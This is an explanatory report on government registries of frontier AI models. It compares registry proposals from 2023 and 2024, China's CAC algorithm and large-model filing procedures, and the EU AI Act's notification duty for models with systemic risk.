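# Government registries of frontier AI models

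## What a model registry is and what it is meant to tell a government

A registry of frontier AI models is an official record, kept by or for a government, of the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. Developers must register their models, the computations that produce the models, or themselves. China, the European Union and the state of New York all require some form of this by law, and the United States federal government had a reporting order until January 2025. The schemes differ a good deal, but most arguments for them start from the problem that officials mainly know what developers choose to tell them about advanced models.

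Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers' knowledge of these systems depended entirely on company disclosures, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why secrecy matters more for frontier AI than for many other industries. A regulator can buy a car, crash it, take it apart and predict its behaviour from public science. But nobody outside the leading companies can rebuild a frontier model, which costs tens of millions of dollars to train, and no settled science predicts what a larger one will do. Querying a finished model gives only a partial picture, because the answers do not show what filters or later training shaped them.

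Officials know least about models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public release brings user complaints, press coverage and outside research, while internal use brings none of these. Regulators therefore have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Kwon and Casper contrast the oversight of internal AI use with that of nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and medicine, where drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

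### Models, training runs and compute

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network. It turns an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and turns the result into text or images. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

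A computer, rather than a programmer, sets these values. It works through an enormous body of examples and adjusts the parameters by trial and error until the network gets better at some task, such as predicting the next word. This process is called a training run, and it may last weeks or months. Developers count the examples in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-3 learned from 499 billion. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, usually follow, and they can change a model's behaviour out of proportion to their size.

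Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from the speed of the hardware, which engineers measure in operations per second. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations per second at full speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers like to use training compute for two reasons. Research on scaling laws has found that models become more capable as compute, data and parameters grow together. A developer can also calculate the compute from its hardware and the length of the run, before anyone tests the model. But compute is only a rough measure of capability, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

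A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Which models qualify changes over time, so a law that uses the term needs a fixed criterion. Several US laws use a threshold of more than 10^26 operations of training compute.

### How registration differs from licences and other tools

The term "model registry" also has a meaning unrelated to government. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, notes that software engineers use it for a private database in which a developer keeps track of its own trained models.

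The most important legal distinction is between a registration and a licence. A licence is permission that a government can refuse, while a registration is a notice that it must accept if complete. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare registration to ticking a box so that officials can monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong, whereas a licence requires officials to review and deliberate first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill, as requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make it a licensing scheme.

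However, some schemes called registration are really licensing. Guha and colleagues mention pesticides, which American manufacturers must "register" with the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency weighs the costs and benefits of each product before registering it.

Laws that require registration often also include other tools, such as incident reports and safety frameworks. An incident report is a notice that something has gone wrong. A registry makes these reports more useful because officials can tell whether two of them concern the same model and which company to call. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and contain risks across its models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements do not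 necessarily give officials a list of models. The advocacy group ARI (2026) asks separately for federal standards for published frameworks and for federal visibility into the models that companies use internally.

Voluntary testing gives officials a much closer look at a model than any registration form could, but only when the company agrees to it. *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to examine models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements earlier.

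### The 2023 proposal

In July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues published a proposal for governments to set up national registries of models above a threshold of size and capability, placed slightly above GPT-4. Developers would have to disclose confidentially each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal.

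New York City began listing its own agencies' algorithmic tools in 2019, and China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021. The 2023 proposal differed in covering the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues published the same month, also listed compulsory reporting, along with audits and whistleblower protection, among the ways to help regulators see how AI is being developed. It treated licences separately, as a stricter tool for the highest-risk activities.

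The argument for starting with registration was that governments did not yet know what to regulate. Registration would let officials learn who was building what, enforce existing law on export controls and biological weapons, and gain some expertise before anyone wrote detailed rules. Hadfield later described this as "legibility", political scientist James Scott's term for the state's ability to see who and what it governs. Land registers, legal surnames and vehicle identification numbers all serve that purpose. On this view, the threshold marks the point where officials can no longer see what is being built. Nobody has to decide first where danger begins, which is an advantage because leading scientists disagree about the danger.

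Hadfield and colleagues' argument that registration would separate scrupulous developers from the rest is weaker. They expected the scrupulous to register and evasion to draw scrutiny to the others. But a developer that neither registers nor sells anything leaves no trace in the registry, so officials would need to hear of it from another source, perhaps an employee or a supplier, before its absence could look suspicious.

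The proposal is also closer to licensing than its language suggests. Officials could not refuse to register a model at the start, but they could remove it later, and de-registration was one of the penalties for deceptive entries. Because using an unregistered model would be illegal, removal would amount to a ban. Hadfield openly accepted this in 2026, describing suspension of a registration as a possible "off-switch" if serious risks come to light.

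### The 2024 design

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the short commentary into a full design. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The report lists four purposes for a registry.

A registry would let officials monitor what leading models can do and forecast where the technology is heading. It would also help with enforcement, because a rule that covers certain models is hard to apply without a list of them. Lawmakers could then use the registry to write later rules for models with particular characteristics. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt and colleagues, argues that policymakers without such information cannot even decide what regulation should aim for. Finally, running a registry would build expertise within government, which would have to employ people who understand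 the entries.

A registry's value depends on how officials use its records. Guha, Cuéllar and colleagues argue that registration is most clearly useful when it informs a particular government decision. They advise regulators to ask first whether a lack of information is what prevents them from making good rules.

Under the 2024 design, a developer would submit information about each model. This would include two measures of size, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one input.

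| Subject | What the developer would enter |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration or tax number, address, emergency contact |
| Identity of the model | A unique name for each version, release date, whether it is still on the market |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether outsiders can get the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
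| Training compute | Total FLOP, including retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data from a list; no sources |
| Architecture | General type and notable innovations, in too little detail to copy |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity; own premises or a named cloud provider; no locations |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and source code |
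| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests the developer has run |
| Functions | A few plain sentences on main uses and any major alternative uses |
| Monitoring after release | What the developer watches for, and what makes it respond or alert officials |

The row on evaluations probably matters most to a government worried about dangerous capabilities, but McKernon and colleagues would not require any particular test, because they judged the science of testing too immature. Developers would therefore report whichever tests they had chosen to run, and a developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would have nothing to report on that risk.

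They leave out licensing mainly because of the same immaturity. Officials would be enforcing standards whose effects nobody yet understood, at considerable cost to developers and to themselves. The report denies that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet it lists licences, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development among the measures a registry could later support, so a wary developer could reasonably expect them to follow.

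The design requires developers to register a model before the public can use it. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier date, which would give officials longer to study an entry. They decided against it because a developer in the middle of training cannot yet report the final compute or the model's capabilities, and because many experimental models are never released. They conceded that a model could do harm before release, if it escaped control during testing or was stolen, and thought governments should eventually look at earlier stages of development. The internal use that Kwon and Casper describe has since made the choice to wait until public release the most doubtful one in the design, because a company could run its strongest model for months on its own research without reporting anything to the registry.

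Models also change after they enter the record, so developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. This is a compromise between quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought burdensome, and annual ones, which would go stale. To limit paperwork, related versions could share an entry as a "family", and developers would make a full new submission when a version exceeded the previous best by, for instance, 20% in size, compute or data.

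### What other registers demand

Both proposals draw comparisons with older industries, which differ widely in how much they must report. A food plant that supplies the American market gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) little more than its name, address, contact details and categories of food. Medical device makers must list each product as well as the establishment, and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

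Chemical registration requires far more information. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must submit its chemical identity, its uses, and data on its safety and toxicity. The European Chemicals Agency and the member states evaluate the submissions, and substances of high concern need authorisation. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, records which agents a laboratory holds, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure. Inspectors verify this information, and key staff undergo background checks.

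Drug registers are at the strict end of the range. According to Convergence Analysis, they usually require clinical evidence of safety and efficacy before a drug is released, so the scheme as a whole is a licensing system that includes a register.

McKernon and colleagues use these examples to argue persuasively that AI gets unusually light treatment. The examples are weaker support for the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose. Officials learn a great deal from the chemical and pathogen registers because someone evaluates the data or visits the laboratory, whereas the 2024 design relies on a detailed form without routine inspection.

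### Where schemes part ways

The laws that followed did not copy either proposal, and "registry" now covers quite different arrangements. They differ first in what they register, which can be a model, a training run, a service that the public uses, or a company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for aiming frontier regulation at large developers instead of models. New York registers developers, and Kwon and Casper observe that this identifies the companies without revealing their internal systems.

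A registry also needs a trigger, the event that creates the duty to register. If companies must register when they plan a training run, officials get months of notice but very little detail. If the trigger is public release, officials get that detail only when the product reaches its users. A compute threshold falls somewhere between the two, and it can cover a model that the company never sells.

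Entries range from a telephone number to a technical dossier. Some registers are open to anyone, while the 2023 and 2024 proposals would restrict nearly all the information to officials. Someone also has to check that the entries are true. The 2024 proposal would require business customers to confirm that a model is registered before using it, but they cannot tell whether its entry is accurate. Guha and colleagues warn that some of what developers write could be verified only through in-depth audits, which regulators may have neither the staff nor the legal power to carry out.

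## China: filing an AI service before the public can use it

China requires companies to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which also supervises online content. In practice, a company cannot release a new chatbot to the Chinese public until the CAC accepts its filing. The scheme grew out of rules for news feeds and deepfakes, not frontier models, and officials still ask mostly about the content a system might show the public.

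The Chinese government has long used filing, or *bei'an*. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), notes that officials keep filing systems for construction projects, published books and even the colours of cars. Most require only a name and a few basic facts, and their purpose is to give the government a record. Under early internet rules, non-commercial websites had to file, while commercial ones needed a licence. The CAC opened its first filing system in 2019, for blockchain services.

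The idea of a registry for algorithms dates from at least 2016, when the search engine Baidu was in trouble over a student who had died after a bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on the site. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry, neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had altered its search results for money. Later, while the CAC was consulting experts on its first algorithm rules, one of them pointed to New York City's list of the algorithms that city agencies use. The Chinese registry applies to private companies instead.

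### From news feeds to chatbots

The first binding rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts, videos or products a person sees. DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), sets out the filing procedure. Under Article 24, a provider has 10 working days after launching a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. Under Article 25, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number if the materials are complete, or to explain why they are not. A company could launch first and file afterwards, and officials had no stated ground for rejecting a complete filing.

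In January 2023 China extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", its legal term for software that generates or edits text, images, sound or video. The new rules also applied to "technical supporters", the companies that supply such software to other businesses (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). A company can be both a technical supporter and a provider to the public. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and website and again for the products it sells to businesses, according to the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

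The government signed the deep-synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules formally covered text generators, but the drafters had not foreseen how powerful or popular such systems would become, and officials soon decided they needed new rules.

Those rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires certain providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 procedure. That procedure alone would let a company file up to ten working days after launching a chatbot. But the older rules on security assessments, in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), require a company to submit its assessment report before it brings a new service online.

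Even then, the company only has to submit the report. Officials review it in writing and may order a new assessment or inspect the company on site. The requirement to wait for a filing number developed in practice, and none of these four sets of rules expressly includes it.

### A trigger without a compute threshold

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The 2018 rules define these as forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams, mini-apps and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to engage in a particular activity. The definition contains no threshold for training compute, model size or measured capability.

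Lawyers advise companies to read the filing duty broadly. 王 and 杨 write in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* ("How should companies understand algorithm filing?") that almost any service that provides information to the public may be covered. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, even if a foreign company developed them. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had sometimes applied it to products meant only for business customers.

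The public-release trigger is more practical than a compute threshold in that nobody has to calculate how many operations a training run used, and the rule does not go out of date as training methods improve. But it has little to do with how powerful a model is. A start-up has to file a modest homework chatbot, while a company that trains a far larger model and keeps it in-house does not have to file. The CAC also receives many filings, and the trigger does not separate the few frontier systems from the rest.

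### The algorithm filing

China now runs two procedures, and a generative AI company often has to complete both. It usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is entirely online.

The company first proves its identity. Once the CAC has approved that information, the company describes the algorithm and the product. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for local businesses, lists four main documents: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The company must also name a person responsible for the algorithm and prove that it employs that person. In the product section, the company gives the number of monthly users and the protections for young people.

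The self-assessment form varies with the type of algorithm, and Pi and colleagues count seven versions. The one for recommendation systems focuses on bias, manipulation and users' freedom of choice, while those for generative AI put more weight on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Officials check the paperwork through the online system, which the lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise considered largely a formality.

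At first, outsiders could judge the registry only by its public entries. The CAC published the first 30 in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found almost nothing of substance in them. A typical entry was a single page with six short answers. For example, the social media platform Weibo described its "hot search" ranking as the sum of three kinds of popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

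Sheehan and Du also examined the CAC's user manual for companies, which contains screenshots of the online form. The form asked for the name and source of every dataset behind the algorithm, whether open-source or built by the company. It also asked whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and required the company to upload its security self-assessment. The public entries contained none of this. The form did not appear to ask for the underlying code or direct access to the algorithm, although some observers had assumed it did.

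A manual can show what officials request, but not how fully companies answer or how well officials understand the answers. Sheehan and Du had no completed self-assessment to examine, and the screenshots left out the pages on risk prevention. They cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. Still, they expected the registry to become more useful, because it would reveal gaps in officials' knowledge and give them a structure for adding further demands. Within a year the CAC had added demands for generative AI.

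### The large-model filing

The added procedure, which lawyers and local officials call large-model filing, is much harder to complete. The Guangzhou guide describes it roughly as follows:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model.
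4. If the provincial office is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. Once the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the case to the CAC, which carries out its own review of the documents and the technology.
6. The CAC issues a filing number, or the company has to start the filing again.

The documents include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules workers followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials receive two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation and one without it, so they can compare what a customer would see with what the model produces on its own.

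Companies prepare for these tests with the help of a national standard, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard, gives minimum sizes for the lists that a company should build:

| List | Minimum size | What it must cover | Updated at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | 17 risks: prohibited content, such as subversion and pornography, and discrimination | Weekly |
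| Test questions on generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks in the standard | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks as the keywords | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, culture and history, as well as gender, age, occupation and health | Monthly |

At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The list of questions the model should answer makes it harder for a company to pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The standard also bars a company from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. When assessors check the data by hand, they take at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96% must be acceptable.

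The 31 risks show what a filing number certifies. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, twelve involve commercial wrongs or the rights of individuals, and two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard separately requires companies to look for software vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors. But no item on the list specifically addresses a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or evade its developer's control. Some of that might fall under "endangering national security", but a company could build all the required lists without measuring any of these abilities.

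It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. Pi and colleagues describe it as, in practice, the benchmark for filing large models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

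Officials could still use the procedure to look for dangerous capabilities, because it already lets them test a model before its release and without its outer filters. They would mainly have to ask different questions and employ people who could interpret the results.

### Registration or licence?

Specialists have disagreed about whether this scheme is registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observations that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. It also quotes Sheehan, who concluded that officials had begun to run the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

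The written law supports Zhang's reading. The 2022 provisions require officials to accept a complete filing within 30 working days, and they put the filing deadline after launch. A separate article in the 2023 measures requires companies to obtain an administrative permit where another law calls for one. That article would be an odd addition if the filing were already a permit.

Yet for large models, practice supports Sheehan. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company receives its number only after two levels of government have reviewed the documents and the technology. Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company might have to fine-tune its model several times before the CAC accepted the model's behaviour. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and point out that the offline part of the process, which includes tests and repeated consultations, has no explicit basis in law.

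Much of the disagreement probably arises because there are two procedures. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing well, and Sheehan's fits the large-model filing. Chinese scholars have not settled the matter either. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, 刘 (2025) reports many disputes about the legal nature of the filing duty for recommendation algorithms and argues that the law should treat filing as a factual administrative act.

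The CAC publishes only successful filings, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on how strict the process is. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a long time. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily blocked the rest, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

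Bit Wise's own evidence comes from interviews with several lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices tested models or only forwarded the documents. According to the Guangzhou guide, Guangdong's provincial office tests models, but practice may differ elsewhere.

Large-model filing is in effect a licence, because an open-ended request for corrections keeps a product off the market as effectively as a refusal. Such a request may even leave the company worse off than a refusal would, since there may be no formal decision to contest. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may respond by focusing on business customers or launching abroad while they wait.

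### What the filing counts measure

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the large-model filing, and the number has since grown more than sixfold. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives those for February 2026. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

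| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Calculated from MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The two columns count different things. A filed service has completed the large-model procedure. A locally registered application uses a model that someone has already filed, usually through a programming interface. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its app, for example, would register the app with the local internet office but would not have to submit a security assessment report. Many registered applications may use the same model, so the sum of the two columns is not the number of AI models in China.

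Local registration has lately grown faster than filing. In September and October 2026, companies registered 224 applications and filed 133 services. Registering apps locally spares the CAC a full review of each one. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up. Once an application is live, its provider must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number, and app stores have begun to ask for algorithm filing numbers. Officials could in principle use this information to find the applications that rely on a model with a serious fault.

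Not all of the 1,245 filed services are frontier models. The latest batch included three services that run on mobile phones and one that offers human-like interaction. According to a University of Cologne article, the CAC and four other agencies issued separate measures for human-like interaction in April 2026, covering services that provide sustained emotional interaction.

The older algorithm registry is counted separately and is much larger. Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Almost nine in ten entries were for generative AI, and about three-quarters of the organisations had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33. Subsidies, as well as new technology, may explain some of the registry's growth, since Shenzhen has offered up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

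A public entry in the algorithm registry may reveal little about an important company. DeepSeek had only two entries. The first appeared in June 2024, so officials had the company on record seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. But that entry may well have described an earlier system, and the public part of an entry gives little more than the names of the company, algorithm and product, the category and the purpose, none of which would have singled out DeepSeek among thousands of others.

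Entries may also be out of date. Companies must report changes to their filed information within 10 working days, but in the November 2026 notice the CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October, when more than a thousand services were already on the list. Developers update their models much more often than that. Perhaps many updates do not alter the information that companies file, but then an entry may be a better description of the system officials tested than of the one people now use.

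### A single system, and a comparison with Britain

On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a single website for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain. The old algorithm and blockchain systems closed the same day, according to its notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The CAC says the new system is meant to standardise filing and make it easier for companies to submit information and for the public to look it up. The notice does not change who must file or what officials test.

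When Pi and colleagues studied the algorithm registry in late 2025, the CAC released entries in batches of Word documents, and anyone analysing them had to download the files and compile the data by hand. A public search function would remove that work but would not add detail to the entries.

Pi and colleagues compared this system with the UK's register of algorithmic tools in government by reading both countries' official rules, guidance and forms and analysing the published entries. Unlike the Chinese system, the British register covers public bodies instead of companies, publishes detailed records on a searchable website, and involves no review of a record before the tool goes into use. Central government departments have had to take part since February 2024, but they face no penalty if they don't. The register held roughly 80 records by 2025.

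One British entry shows the weakness of publication without enforcement. In 2022 two police forces published a record for a planned tool to assess the risk of domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment, which made the entry far more informative than Weibo's. By 2025 they had put the tool on hold, but they had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, so the hold was known only from other sources.

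The study identifies three uses for a register. It can show the general shape of an industry even when individual entries contain little detail, as the figures on Chinese companies do. It can support oversight, provided registration is compulsory and someone checks the entries and can impose consequences. A government can also add new duties to it, as China did when it extended filing from recommendation algorithms to deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions.

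That last use is the most relevant to frontier models, since it suggests that a modest registry can become a strict one without a new law. The comparison is less useful for judging whether either register works, because Pi and colleagues studied how the schemes are meant to operate and could not observe how Chinese officials verify technical submissions. The two countries also had different goals for their registers, so design alone cannot explain differences in the results.

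### Models that never have to appear

China examines only those large models that will be offered to the public, and it does so before the public can use them. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to people in mainland China. According to the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), the government added this exemption after public comments on the April 2023 draft. They welcomed it because it eased the burden on research and reassured businesses that wanted to use AI tools to make their own staff more efficient.

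China's exemption for internal use makes sense for an office assistant, but it also covers the internal use of frontier models that worries Kwon and Casper. This leaves a wider gap than a compute threshold would, because internal models are exempt regardless of computing power.

Training runs are missing for the same reason. A company does not have to notify the CAC when it plans or starts a run, or when a run passes a certain number of operations. The filing does cover training data, and inspectors can require a provider to explain where the data came from and how workers labelled it. By then the model already exists, so officials can delay its release but cannot influence how the company trained it.

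A developer that only publishes a model's weights might not have to file. The 2023 measures define a provider as a person or organisation that uses generative AI technology to provide services, including through programming interfaces, and they do not mention developers that post weights for others to download. The CAC could interpret the definition more broadly, however, and a company that also runs a public chatbot has to file the chatbot anyway. Anyone who later used the weights to offer a service to the Chinese public would need to file that service, but refusing it a filing number would not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

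## The European Union: notifying the Commission and entering a public database

The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, contains two separate registration duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which must publish a list of these models. Companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing must enter each product in a database, most of which is open to the public. A frontier model belongs on the Commission's list, but being a frontier model does not by itself require an entry in the database.

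The EU notification can be due before training begins, much earlier than China's filing, which a company makes when its service is nearly finished. The EU notification also contains far less information, and the developer can go ahead without waiting for an answer.

### Who must notify

The Act puts the duty on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this and other terms. They are not binding, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

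Most providers of general-purpose models do not have to notify anyone. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider usually has to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The duty to notify applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the Act (the Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026), a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so in practice the trigger is a number that the developer can calculate itself.

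The duty also applies to models released free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the market, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. The EU's rules therefore cover a developer that publishes weights without running any service, while China's rules may not.

Under the guidelines, a company also becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company must send its own notification. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold instead. The Commission expected few modifications to be that large in 2025 but thought the number might grow.

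### Two weeks, counted from the plan

Under *Article 52* of the Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

The wording about knowing in advance greatly affects when a developer must report. A run that takes eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations passes 10^25 after about 28 hours. If the two weeks ran only from that point, the developer could finish the whole run and still have more than three days to report it.

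In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run, based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. It reasons that a large run takes a lot of planning and that providers have to set aside the computing power before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider has to keep track of actual and expected compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the model later looks likely to cross the threshold.

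The Commission gets early notice, but not necessarily before training begins. Under the guidelines, a developer should make its estimate before training and then has up to two weeks to send the result. A developer that finishes the estimate the night before training could be well into the run, or even done with a short one, when it notifies the Commission. Companies that plan their runs months ahead should have to notify much sooner, provided they do not put off the calculation.

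### What the Commission receives

A notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Under the guidelines, a notification based on compute should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

The notification covers little more than training compute, one of the twelve subjects in McKernon and colleagues' design. Officials learn from it that a very large model is coming and whom to contact, but not what the model can do, which the developer does not know before training either.

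Officials learn more through other channels. Companies submit notifications through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, use the platform to submit their safety frameworks and model reports, while those that have not signed use it to explain how they intend to comply. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and that it has held technical discussions with them about their risk assessments. A short notification may therefore be enough if it leads to these fuller documents, although they come from duties separate from registration.

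One notification may also cover many products. The Commission counts a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, including later development by the same provider. A company could fine-tune a model repeatedly and sell the results under several names, and the Commission's record would still show one model. Unlike McKernon and colleagues' design, the guidelines do not require a new submission when a provider's own update is much larger than the last version, although the provider must continue its risk assessment throughout.

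### Contesting the label

A provider can argue in its notification that its model crosses the threshold but, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It might argue, for instance, that the model is large but not especially capable. The provider has to supply the evidence, which can include benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts of those results. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected use of tools.

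Oddly, a company therefore has a reason to send a technical dossier if it wants to show that its model is mediocre, but can send only a number and an explanation of the arithmetic if it accepts the label for the most powerful model in the world.

Officials decide whether to grant an exemption by comparing the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model that would not qualify one year might qualify if it were built a few years later. Safety measures do not count in favor of an exemption, because the Commission holds that a model with strong safeguards still poses the underlying risks, which the provider must keep assessing and containing.

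A provider that contests the systemic-risk label must still meet all its duties in the meantime. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If it then rejects them, the provider has been bound by the rules for systemic-risk models since its model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those rules stop applying from the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on misleading information.

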